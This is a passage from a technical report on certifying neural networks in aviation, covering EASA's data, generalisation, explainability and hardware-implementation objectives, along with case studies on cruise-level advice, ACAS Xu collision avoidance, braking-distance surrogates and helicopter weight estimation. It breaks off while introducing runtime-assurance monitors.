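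Showing that the data are complete and representative is harder. Complete data cover the whole operational design domain, and representative data include conditions about as often as they occur in service. One method EASA suggests is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, and most will have no examples in any realistic collection. For performance evaluation, EASA asks applicants to cover every pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, for a total of 1,125. Covering these is manageable, but it can miss a problem that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as a low sun, a wet sign and an angled approach.

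Some relevant differences between pictures do not fit into such a list. EASA accepts that nobody can write down every possible background. The first CoDANN project proposed a separate program that estimates whether a data set comes from the intended conditions. The applicant would test this program on data sets from those conditions and on unsuitable ones, which needs no labels. But someone still has to choose the unsuitable sets, and the program may not detect kinds of unsuitable data that they did not think of.

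EASA sought better methods through MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The project found early on that applicants must assess data completeness case by case with several tools, and that most cases need extensive expert work and judgement. One of its tools compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that a person can look for clusters and gaps in a plot. Another searches for regions so complex that they probably need more examples, but neither tool gives a score above which a data set is complete.

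Incomplete records can matter even for a function with little effect on safety. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried out a scoring scheme on a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. The network met its accuracy requirements, but its data lost marks because some records lacked details of light and weather. In later tests, the network's performance fell with noise and changing conditions.

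### Training that someone could repeat

Before training, the applicant must write down what kind of model it will use, the training algorithm and settings, how it will choose the starting weights, and the performance it expects. After training, it must show that the process is reproducible. Training usually begins from random weights, so training twice can produce two networks that score the same but make different mistakes. EASA therefore asks how much the result changes when the random start is different, a few training examples are replaced, or some labels are wrong.

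EASA describes choosing a model as a balance between bias and variance. A model with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, while one with high variance depends too much on its particular training examples. Developers usually pick the model with the lowest error on the validation set. EASA says they may choose a simpler one with higher bias if it still meets its accuracy requirement, because simpler models are easier to train and explain and may do better on new data. The guidance therefore allows applicants to give up some accuracy for assurance but does not require it.

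### How much worse the model may be on new data

The sign detector will process images it was never tested on. EASA requires a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to build it. The bound's usefulness depends on whether the developer also used that data to choose the model.

Suppose that training has finished and the network is fixed. The applicant tests it on n new pictures, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in service. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than a tolerance ε:

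P(|true error − measured error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the applicant wants this chance to be at most δ, it needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai applies this to the sign detector. The required miss rate is 0.1 and the highest tolerable rate is 0.124, so he takes half the difference, 0.012, as the tolerance. With δ = 0.001, the applicant needs 26,393 pictures. The pictures must be independent, so twelve pictures of one approach do not count as twelve independent samples.

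Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it tends to overstate how many pictures are needed. If the true miss rate is near 0.1, a normal approximation reduces the number to about 6,800. But the number grows with the square of the precision required. To know an error rate to within 10⁻⁵, an applicant would need 38 billion pictures by Hoeffding's formula, though far fewer would be enough if the network made no errors.

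The formula does not work in the same way for training data. The developer chose the weights because they did well on those examples, so the score overstates how well the network will do on new ones. If the developer picks the best of 100 finished networks by their scores on one test set, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once, and the requirement rises from 26,393 pictures to about 42,400. EASA warns that if the developer looks at the test errors and retrains to fix them, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new one.

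Training in effect chooses among every network that the weights could describe. The bound EASA gives for this case uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that the available models could label in every possible way. A high value means that training can find a model to fit almost any labels, including wrong ones, so a good training score proves little. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true error is below:

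√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.001. A VC dimension of ten is typical of a simple formula with about ten adjustable numbers. One million is modest for an image network, since a network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of weights.

| Pictures | Fixed model, new test set | Training set, d = 10 | Training set, d = 1 million |
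|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.83 |
| 10 million | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.55 |
| 100 million | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.23 |

Even if the large network made no errors on a million training pictures, the bound would still allow it to be wrong on 83% of new ones. Reducing the gap to 0.012 would take about 84 billion pictures. The bound is this loose because it covers every model that training could have chosen and every possible distribution of data. Networks often do much better in practice, but an applicant cannot rely on this without other evidence.

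The first CoDANN project reached the same conclusion, and EASA adopted it. For large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. EASA suggests compressing the network, which can tighten them. It also suggests using bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set as well as the training set.

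This weakens the case that the objective forces developers to use small models. Training data can give a useful bound for a small model, but the test needs the same number of pictures for a network of any size. The main burden on an applicant is getting labelled test data. Both bounds also assume that the pictures resemble those the aircraft will encounter. A precise bound computed from pictures taken on clear days can't be relied on in snow, so the bounds are only as trustworthy as the evidence that the pictures are representative.

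### Testing for stability and adverse conditions

The applicant then measures the finished model on the test set and uses the result in the safety assessment. Besides average accuracy, EASA asks for stability, meaning that small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, do not change the output much. The applicant has to check this throughout the operational design domain, including its edges. Robustness covers harsher cases, such as fog, images from outside the intended conditions and inputs deliberately constructed to cause errors.

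A solver can prove mathematically that changing the pixels of one picture by up to a given amount will not make the network miss the sign. If the proof fails, the solver may find a picture that fools the network, and the developer can add it to the training data. But each proof covers only one picture and its close variations. EASA calls these methods promising but says they appear limited to such local evaluations.

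Robustness was one of MLEAP's three subjects, along with representative data and guarantees of generalisation. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the final report, says that the partners identified methods and tools, assessed them on complex aviation examples, and proposed a general procedure for carrying out the W. EASA is using the results in its rulemaking and in the committee writing ED-324. The project gave applicants better methods and tools, but they still have to argue for each product that the evidence is sufficient.

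### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA separates two kinds of explainability because engineers and pilots need different information. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who may want to know what a network has learned overall or why it gave a particular answer. For the sign detector, an engineer could mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. If those parts were the grass around the sign, the network might have learned where signs usually stand without learning to read them.

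Operational explainability serves the people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA judges an explanation by whether it is understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. A message that the camera is dirty and the system cannot detect signs could help a pilot approaching a closed taxiway, but a coloured map of influential pixels would not. The existing guidance on cockpit displays is enough for a system that only adds to what the pilot can perceive. The new objectives start with systems that help the pilot choose what to do.

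Besides providing explanations, the system must indicate its level of confidence, check that its inputs and outputs stay within their intended limits, and record enough data for someone to reconstruct what it did. For an airborne system, investigators need this record to be in memory that can survive a crash. The applicant must build and verify these extra functions, and some of them use processing capacity.

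EASA acknowledges that the learning assurance process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. It asks applicants to identify who needs explanations and which methods will provide them, but it does not require anyone to understand every weight. It presents the methods for image networks as examples and expects them to change with research. The rule therefore does not exclude deep networks, but it gives applicants a reason to prefer a model that engineers can inspect directly.

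### From the training computer to the aircraft

At the middle of the W, the applicant has a verified model on a training computer. Engineers then remove the parts needed only for training, convert the model to another format and generate code for a different processor. Cima and colleagues say it is fundamental that the performance guarantees still hold on the new processor.

The order of additions can change a network's answers. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A network performs thousands or millions of additions, and a new processor or compiler may reorder them.

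One solution is to reproduce the trained model's answers bit for bit. Valot and colleagues, who work for Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, consider this very demanding because it would mean reproducing the details of a training program that changes regularly. They propose a definition of semantics preservation that allows small differences, provided that the flown model still meets every requirement the trained model met.

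The applicant measures how far the trained model is from each limit and uses this margin as an error budget. Suppose the average error must not exceed R, and the trained model's average error is E. If the flown model's answers never differ from the trained model's by more than ε, then the flown model's average error is at most E + ε, so it meets the requirement as long as ε ≤ R − E.

This was tested on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 measurements. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. A stricter requirement, on how much of the variation in weight the model explains, allowed a difference of only 0.008. The model was then run with several number formats on 4,288 test examples.

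| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version gave the same largest difference on an embedded processor, with compiler optimisations switched off, as on an ordinary server, so the method works for a small network. On a second helicopter model, which estimates loads on the aircraft, 14-bit integers also failed. Valot and colleagues checked the differences only on test examples and note that a sound limit for all inputs needs further research.

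The budget creates a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Storing numbers in fewer bits lets a processor run a network faster and in less memory, but it uses up the margin by which the model exceeds its requirements. A model that barely meets its requirements has almost no margin and must be copied nearly exactly. A developer can also round the weights before the final verification, so that the applicant measures the rounded model's accuracy. EASA requires optimisations that change a model's behaviour, such as rounding or removing weights, to be made before that verification.

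The tools are also better suited to ordinary designs. None of the code generators that Valot and colleagues considered could handle the weight estimator's recurrent layers, which process a series of measurements in order, so the team had to rebuild the model by hand in a tool for safety-critical software. Rebuilding by hand is possible for a network with three such layers, but much less practical for one with hundreds of layers of several kinds.

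The applicant must also show that the processor will produce every answer in time. EASA already has guidance for custom chips and for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers can configure. It says that graphics processors, which most developers use to train networks, need their own guidance. Their many parallel tasks can interfere with each other in complex ways, and the order of processing may vary from run to run.

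Airbus and ONERA researchers explored an alternative in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025). They started from an open design for running networks on an FPGA. The same design inspired an accelerator that Daedalean has used. The design's usual compiler makes so many changes to a network that they are hard to trace, so the researchers wrote a simpler one. It saves the result of each step and fixes the sequence of operations in advance, which makes the running time more predictable. They demonstrated it in simulation on LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s for reading handwritten digits, and think it could handle larger networks.

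Once the model is on its target hardware, the applicant repeats the accuracy, stability and robustness tests. It then tests the model with the actual sensors and the rest of the system. A final review checks that the data covered the operational design domain and that no verification step is missing.

### What is forbidden and what is only expensive

In the second issue of the Concept Paper, EASA does not accept a model that continues to learn in service, and the applicant has to confirm that its system cannot do so. A network that learned from each airport it visited might read local signs better over time, but it would no longer be the network that the applicant tested. The paper limits unsupervised learning to DAL D, below the general limit of DAL C, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to provide for it. Applicants have no objectives to follow for reinforcement learning unless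 EASA adopts the proposed third issue.

Applicants can use most other designs if they can produce the required evidence. For example, an applicant may start from a network that another company trained, but must show that it suits the new task and switch off any unused functions. If the applicant retrains the network, nearly all the data and training objectives apply to the new version. If the applicant uses the network unchanged, it can rely on the supplier's documents for much of the training evidence, but must meet those objectives itself where the documents fall short. A popular network whose publisher has not disclosed the training data would be hard to certify, although no rule singles it out.

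Changes after approval also take a lot of work. Moving an approved function to a new airport requires more data, a new generalisation bound and another round of verification. Retraining with a newer version of the training software repeats most of the training and verification work, even if the task and the data stay the same. Moving a model to a new processor takes less work, because the applicant can reuse the evidence from training. Companies therefore have a reason to keep a working model unchanged, even after better training methods become available.

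No objective limits a network's size, but several make a small one easier to justify. Engineers can more easily explain a small network, copy it faithfully to flight hardware and predict its running time. A simpler model must still meet its accuracy requirement, so the only accuracy lost is beyond what the safety assessment demanded. That extra accuracy could still have been useful, since a sign detector that missed one picture in a hundred would warn crews more reliably than one that missed one in ten. But the applicant gets no credit for the difference once the requirement is met.

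## What assurance cost in four avionics functions

EASA lets an applicant choose a simpler, less accurate model that is easier to justify, but its guidance cannot show how much accuracy real projects have given up. Published details of four functions give some idea. The functions are advice on cruising altitude, collision avoidance for drones, and estimates of an aircraft's braking distance and a helicopter's weight.

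For the first three functions, conventional software or a table can already supply the answer but needs a lot of computing time or memory, so engineers train a network, called a surrogate, to imitate it. A surrogate is much easier to assure because engineers can work out the right answer for any input they want to check. No conventional program on board calculates the helicopter's weight from its flight data, so engineers can check the weight-estimating network only against recorded flights.

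### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level advice

The best cruising altitude changes during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and the wind shifts. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilot. The conventional design uses a computationally intensive algorithm, which Collins replaced with a small neural network. A poor suggestion might waste fuel, but the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function needs only DAL D.

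Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper that described the network and the conditions it was meant for, explained where the training data came from and how training worked, and gave test results. The two sides then agreed how this evidence could show compliance, and recorded the agreement in the issue paper mentioned earlier. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the issue paper covers several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

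Neither Collins nor the FAA seems to have published the network's accuracy, memory use or speed. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Testing it took more than a year of work with the FAA. Pilots get a recommendation with either design, so the only known burden is the time and money that Collins and the FAA spent. They spent much of it because this was the first application, and a second applicant should need less.

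### Collision avoidance: what the tables do

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, and ACAS Xu is the version for drones. The standard design of ACAS Xu uses lookup tables, though people often cite the system as a neural network that flies on aircraft.

For horizontal manoeuvres, the system uses the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then looks up a score for each of five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) and issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers calculate these scores in advance with an optimisation method that balances the risk of collision against the disruption of unnecessary turns.

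The tables are large because they need an entry for every combination of conditions. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values for each input. There are 10 times, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft:

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 ≈ 90 million combinations

The system has five such tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each takes up 944 MB, for a total of about 4.7 GB. A recent GE Aerospace flight management computer has 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

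Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and Michael Owen proposed replacing the tables with small neural networks. The best-known version has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and together they need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, describes this as a design that researchers "explored as a potential replacement" for the table. Pagetti (2023), who worked on a later design, also presents the networks as a Stanford proposal.

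The standard for ACAS Xu dates from December 2020. Boniol and colleagues write that the system relies on certified tables, which contain the exact logic used in operation. There is little public information about the equipment in service, and Christensen and colleagues still describe ACAS X as a future system that current avionics cannot hold. None of these accounts reports that the networks have entered service, so they do not support the claim that ACAS X uses a neural network in flight.

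### How well the networks copy the tables

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it is a turn.

An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, because most combinations of conditions need no manoeuvre. If 95% of the entries were "clear of conflict", a program that never advised a turn would match the table at least 95% of the time. The networks are least accurate near the boundaries between advisories, where a small change in the other aircraft's position can change the correct advisory.

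The network can disagree with the table without causing a collision. It might advise a weak left turn where the table advises a strong one, or start the turn a second later. *Reluplex* reports that a network can sometimes outperform the table, because its output varies smoothly between the table's entries. Agreement with the table is therefore an imperfect measure of safety. But engineers have already examined the table, so each departure from it needs its own justification.

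### Proofs about the networks

Simulation is one way to examine these departures, and earlier certification work on the tables had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts continuous inputs, so no number of simulations can cover them all. The program Reluplex could prove some properties for every input in a given range. For example, a property might require the network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is behind and flying more slowly.

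In these networks, each hidden neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which a solver can handle exactly. But a network with 300 hidden neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, which made proofs possible for networks of this size.

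Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks and proved them for some of the networks. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same properties against the tables and found that four of the ten fail on at least one table. These results need not contradict each other, since the proofs covered only part of the system. But a network that copied a table perfectly would also fail any property the table fails. Proving such a property for a network would show only that the network differs from the table, and somebody would have to decide which is right.

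Verifying a property of a single output also doesn't cover what happens after the aircraft turns and the network gives new advice. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) bounded the network's outputs and the aircraft's movement, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. They proved that simplified systems modelled on ACAS X were safe within those bounds. When they allowed the aircraft to move more freely, some encounters became potentially unsafe. One remedy was to lower the penalty the system assigns to issuing an alert, so that it alerts more readily. The capability cost is that pilots would receive more unnecessary advice.

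### Combining networks with tables

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed a hybrid design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the possible conditions into small boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each one. Where the tools could not confirm this, the system stored the relevant part of the table. In flight, it would check the stored entries first and use the network only if it found none. A related paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, described how such evidence could support an argument under the coming industry standard.

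The demonstration covered only a small part of the problem, with both aircraft's speeds fixed and vertical separation already lost, but this still left 304,000 boxes. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases, and table entries corrected the rest. Accounts differ on how much memory was needed. Boniol and colleagues cite about 65 MB for a version with one input fixed, compared with about 0.5 MB for the original networks that represent one table, which suggests that the guarantee took up most of the space. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks in the 2021 design took 122 to 218 MB and the stored table entries less than 0.2 MB, so by those figures the guarantee used almost no memory.

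Christensen and colleagues built a newer version for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They trained the networks on every point in each table, compared every answer with the table, and stored the points where the network was wrong. Because the networks will only be queried at points in the tables, this method compresses a known table and never has to handle unseen data.

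| System | Points the networks get right | Networks | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every point and returns a result in under 60 microseconds on a workstation, while ACAS X needs a new one about once a second. For conditions between points, the system uses the nearest point, so the guarantee does not cover the rounding error.

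Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that ACAS X would need, but the simplified systems cover far fewer conditions. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million points and the vertical one about 36 million. A plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the hybrids take. More compact storage could shrink the vertical hybrid to an estimated 20 MiB. At this scale, the network saves little or no memory. It might save memory in the full system, which could have over a billion points in each part, but nobody has shown this.

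### An exact alternative to the network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the full horizontal tables without machine learning. They wrote each combination of conditions as a string of binary digits and turned the table into a branching series of yes-or-no questions about those digits. Where two branches led to identical sets of answers, they stored the shared part once. This structure, called a binary decision diagram, works well because large neighbouring regions of the table have the same advice.

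The table below shows the memory needed for all five tables and the average time for one answer on a desktop computer.

| Design | Memory for all five tables | Average time per answer | Matches the tables at every point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | 4,720 MB | 123 microseconds | Yes |
| Neural networks | About 2.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds | No |
| Decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | 0.45 microseconds | Yes |

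On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, while the networks took 72 to 514. The original tables would not fit on those computers.

The diagrams store only the best advice and leave out the cost values of the alternatives. ACAS Xu needs those values to choose a manoeuvre when several aircraft are nearby, so the diagrams work for only one intruder at a time. Adding the values would make the diagrams much larger, and Boniol and colleagues leave this problem open. The hybrids from Christensen and colleagues would have the same limitation, since their networks also learn only the best advice.

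The networks' advantage over the tables was their smaller size. Keeping the tables takes more memory, and so perhaps a more expensive computer, but it doesn't make the advice worse. For encounters with one intruder, exact compression of the tables now saves most of the memory that the networks would. A learned system might give better advice than the tables. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes learning a new policy from scratch, with more information, more possible manoeuvres and several intruders. If somebody builds such a system and it works, leaving it out would be a real capability cost. Such a system would also rely on reinforcement learning, which the draft standard excludes.

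### Braking distance: making errors fall on the safe side

If an aircraft needs 1,600 metres to stop, an onboard estimate of 1,500 metres puts it in danger, while an estimate of 1,700 may cause an unnecessary warning or lead the crew to choose a longer runway. Authorities have validated detailed models of braking distance, but these can be too large or slow to run on board. A surrogate network, trained to approximate such a model, is small enough, but an ordinary one is about as likely to underestimate the distance as to overestimate it.

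The simplest correction is to add a fixed amount to every answer. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, by Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, describes how to choose the amount and limit the probability that the corrected answer is still too low. It also changes the training so that the network avoids the few large underestimates that would force engineers to add a large amount to every answer.

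*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports results from Airbus. An ordinary network underestimated braking distance in 55% of cases, with a mean squared error of 5.3. After the correction, underestimates fell to at most 1 in 100,000 on the test data, but the mean squared error rose to 94 with the new training method and to between 112 and 142 with other methods. With the new method, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rose roughly fourfold, from about 2.3 to 9.7. The slides give no unit, so we can't convert this into metres of runway.

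The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test result. The guarantee is that at most 4 answers in 10,000 will be too low, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the test data were misleading enough to make this false. Like the bounds for image networks, it depends on conditions in service resembling the data.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) presents a method whose guarantee covers every input. The method requires the correct answer to move in one direction as each input increases, just as braking distance increases with landing speed. Engineers then build a network with no negative weights, so that its output can only move in the same direction.

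Suppose that the detailed model gives 1,500 metres at 120 knots and 1,620 metres at 125 knots. The engineers train the network to answer at least 1,620 metres at 120 knots. Its answers can't decrease as speed rises, so it will also give at least 1,620 metres at every speed up to 125 knots, where the true distance is never more than that. With several inputs, the engineers divide the range of conditions into boxes and apply the same rule to the corners of each one. For any condition x in a box:

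network(x) ≥ network(lowest corner) ≥ model(highest corner) ≥ model(x)

After training, they check the first corner of every box. If the network's output is too low at any of these corners, they train again, with a larger network if necessary.

At 120 knots, the network in this example adds at least 120 metres. Smaller boxes would reduce this distance, but with six inputs, halving the width of the boxes requires 64 times as many. Gauffriau and colleagues therefore also developed a version that uses small boxes only where the answer changes quickly.

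They tested the method on an unnamed aircraft function with six inputs. The aircraft compares the function's output with a threshold to determine whether it can safely take some action. The results again have no unit.

| Network | Typical (root mean square) error | Test answers at or above the true value | Guaranteed for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Trained to answer 300 too high | 302.6 | 100% | No |
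| Guaranteed, equal boxes | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Guaranteed, boxes adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The guaranteed network's error is about 94 times that of the ordinary one. Most of the difference comes from the size of the boxes. The model's values at the highest and lowest corners of a box differ by 262.7 on average, because 150,000 points spread over six inputs allow only about seven values per input. More calculations with the detailed model would reduce the error, so part of it results from the engineers' choice to limit computing time. Adding 300 to every answer from the ordinary network is nearly as inaccurate as the guaranteed method and gives no proof.

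The aircraft takes the action less often with the guaranteed network, but only when doing so is safe. Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application. The network stores about 17,000 numbers, roughly a tenth as many as the data it replaces.

The large error is partly a result of this method. Newer tools can calculate upper and lower limits on a finished network's error without requiring its output to move in only one direction as an input changes, and Ducoffe reports that they can help reduce the overestimate. For some types of network, an exact check of the braking-distance surrogate took less than ten hours on a laptop. A surrogate that always overestimates could still mislead crews if its predicted distance got shorter as the runway got wetter. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) therefore lists consistent movement in one direction, for selected inputs, as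 a property to verify in surrogates.

None of this work compares the networks with the braking-distance systems that aircraft already carry. A useful comparison would be with equipment that meets EUROCAE's 2017 standard for runway overrun warnings. Without one, we know how much less capable the guaranteed network is than an ordinary one, but not whether crews using it would be better or worse off than today's crews.

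### The helicopter that estimates its own weight

Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them in flight. Operators instead add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel, passengers and cargo, and the result is deliberately pessimistic. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings, because a heavy helicopter climbs more slowly. It would also show how worn the mechanical parts are, so operators could avoid replacing them too early.

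*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff. It uses 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken twice a second for 12.5 seconds. Airbus Helicopters trained it on flights by customers around the world. The engineers assumed the function would need DAL C, the highest level the draft standard covers.

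On 2,110 test examples, the average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, against a limit of 3%. For a helicopter with a maximum of 10 tonnes, a 1.9% error would be 190 kg. By repeatedly resampling the test data, the engineers estimated with 99% confidence that the average error would stay below 2% for flights outside the test set.

The engineers also changed the network to make it easier to justify. Some functions in the original design had outputs that could grow without limit, which might overflow the computer's number format, and others took a lot of computing time. The engineers replaced both kinds with a simple operation that keeps each value between 0 and 1, then used a formal method to prove that every intermediate result would fit. This change affects accuracy, and Valot and colleagues say the network may need more training afterwards. They do not give the accuracy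 before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They required the model to give identical answers after it was copied to flight hardware, whereas their 2025 work on semantics preservation allowed small differences. The copy met this requirement in eight of nine configurations of processor, compiler and number format. The ninth combined multiplication and addition in one step and rounded differently, which a stricter compiler setting fixed. The model runs on computers that helicopters already carry, so the exact copy required no new hardware.

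The assurance covers only the average error, so an individual estimate could be much further off. The weight figure used now is meant to err on the heavy side, which protects crews who use it to judge climb performance. The network errs in both directions, so it sometimes reports a helicopter as lighter than it is. Engineers could add a margin, as they did for braking distance, but would lose part of the improvement. A second model is supposed to detect flights unlike the training data, but it uses unsupervised learning, which the draft standard does not cover.

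Valot and colleagues call their work a good starting point for certification but do not report an approval. They also do not give the existing method's typical error, so we can't tell how much more accurate the network is, though it probably is more accurate.

### What verification can do now

The early ACAS Xu proofs were slow even for small networks. In her 2022 slides, Ducoffe reports that a complete check of 304,000 boxes took 198 hours for a network from the Reluplex work, but 4 hours and 20 minutes for one trained to resist small input changes. So engineers can make a network easier to verify when they train it. They can also add a final layer that changes any answer that breaks a stated rule. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) used this method to guarantee that all 45 ACAS Xu networks followed the rules, with a reported accuracy of 100%. The method depends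 on the rules being right, and some of the ACAS Xu rules don't hold for the tables.

More recent work covers the whole system in more realistic conditions. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber (2025) considers controllers whose outputs are slightly wrong because of rounding in the hardware. Teuber calculates how much error a safety proof can tolerate and uses the result to choose number formats. For vertical collision avoidance, the existing proof tolerated a limited amount of error.

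Size is still the main obstacle to proving a network's properties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact solvers at a few thousand neurons. Faster methods calculate approximate bounds on the output and can handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance that found none was both complete and scalable. The networks for braking distance and helicopter weight are small enough for useful proofs, but networks that interpret camera images usually have millions of weights.

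No one can list every image that a camera might produce, so researchers have replaced the camera with a second network that generates images and verified the combined system. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) evaluates this approach on an aircraft steering along a runway and a car braking for an obstacle. The braking problem was still unsolved in September 2026. Even a complete proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce, so engineers would need separate evidence that a real camera's images don't differ in important ways.

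### Which functions lost performance

Whether assurance reduced capability depends on the comparison. A certified network can perform better than the system it replaces and still perform worse than a network that didn't need certification.

| Function | Compared with the conventional system | Compared with a network built without the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise level | Less computation, amount unpublished | No loss reported |
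| Collision avoidance, hybrid design | Same advice at the table's points | More memory, more faithful advice |
| Braking distance | Small enough to carry, but less accurate than the detailed model | Typical error about four times as large |
| Helicopter weight | Probably more accurate, amount unpublished | Loss from the simpler design unpublished |

Braking distance is the only one of the four functions where engineers accepted a measured loss of accuracy for assurance. In collision avoidance, assurance made the advice match the tables more closely but took extra memory, and the amount varies widely between designs. The weight estimator offers a new capability, which the assurance work does not appear to have removed.

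These cases provide little evidence that companies will give up a better product. The accurate braking network meets the first two conditions for an accepted capability cost, because it was available and the engineers rejected it on the grounds that its errors could be dangerous. But it was a research design, and the published work does not describe a competitor willing to sell the less cautious version. The ACAS Xu networks were also available, but there is no record of a manufacturer or regulator rejecting them for lack of assurance. The table was already the established design, and a network whose output differed from the table's in at least 30% of the cases requiring a turn was not clearly more capable.

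## Monitors and backup functions around a learned component

Engineers can also leave a network as it is and limit the harm its mistakes can do. In a design called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks the network during operation, and a trusted backup takes over when the aircraft or car is about to become unsafe. Runtime assurance is meant to handle errors that nobody has found, whereas the hybrid collision-avoidance designs fell back on stored table entries for errors that engineers had found before the flight.

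The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha, and engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft.

### How control passes to the backup

Suppose a neural network chooses the path of a drone that must stay above 100 metres. A monitor checks the drone's altitude and rate of descent, and a switch passes on the network's commands while both are acceptable. Otherwise, the switch passes on the commands of a simple conventional autopilot, which makes the drone climb. The monitor can return control to the network once the drone is high enough.

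ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes this arrangement for drones. It calls the network a "complex function", a term for anything developed without the usual aviation assurance. The standard also requires an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use it.

The monitor has two limits. The drone must never go below the outer limit, which is 100 metres in this example. The backup takes over at the inner limit, which is somewhat higher. If the drone goes below 100 metres, the whole arrangement has failed, even if the backup was already in control.

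One of the standard's examples is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. The pilot, who might be disoriented or unconscious, is the unassured function here. The system intervenes only when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

### Why the network needs less evidence

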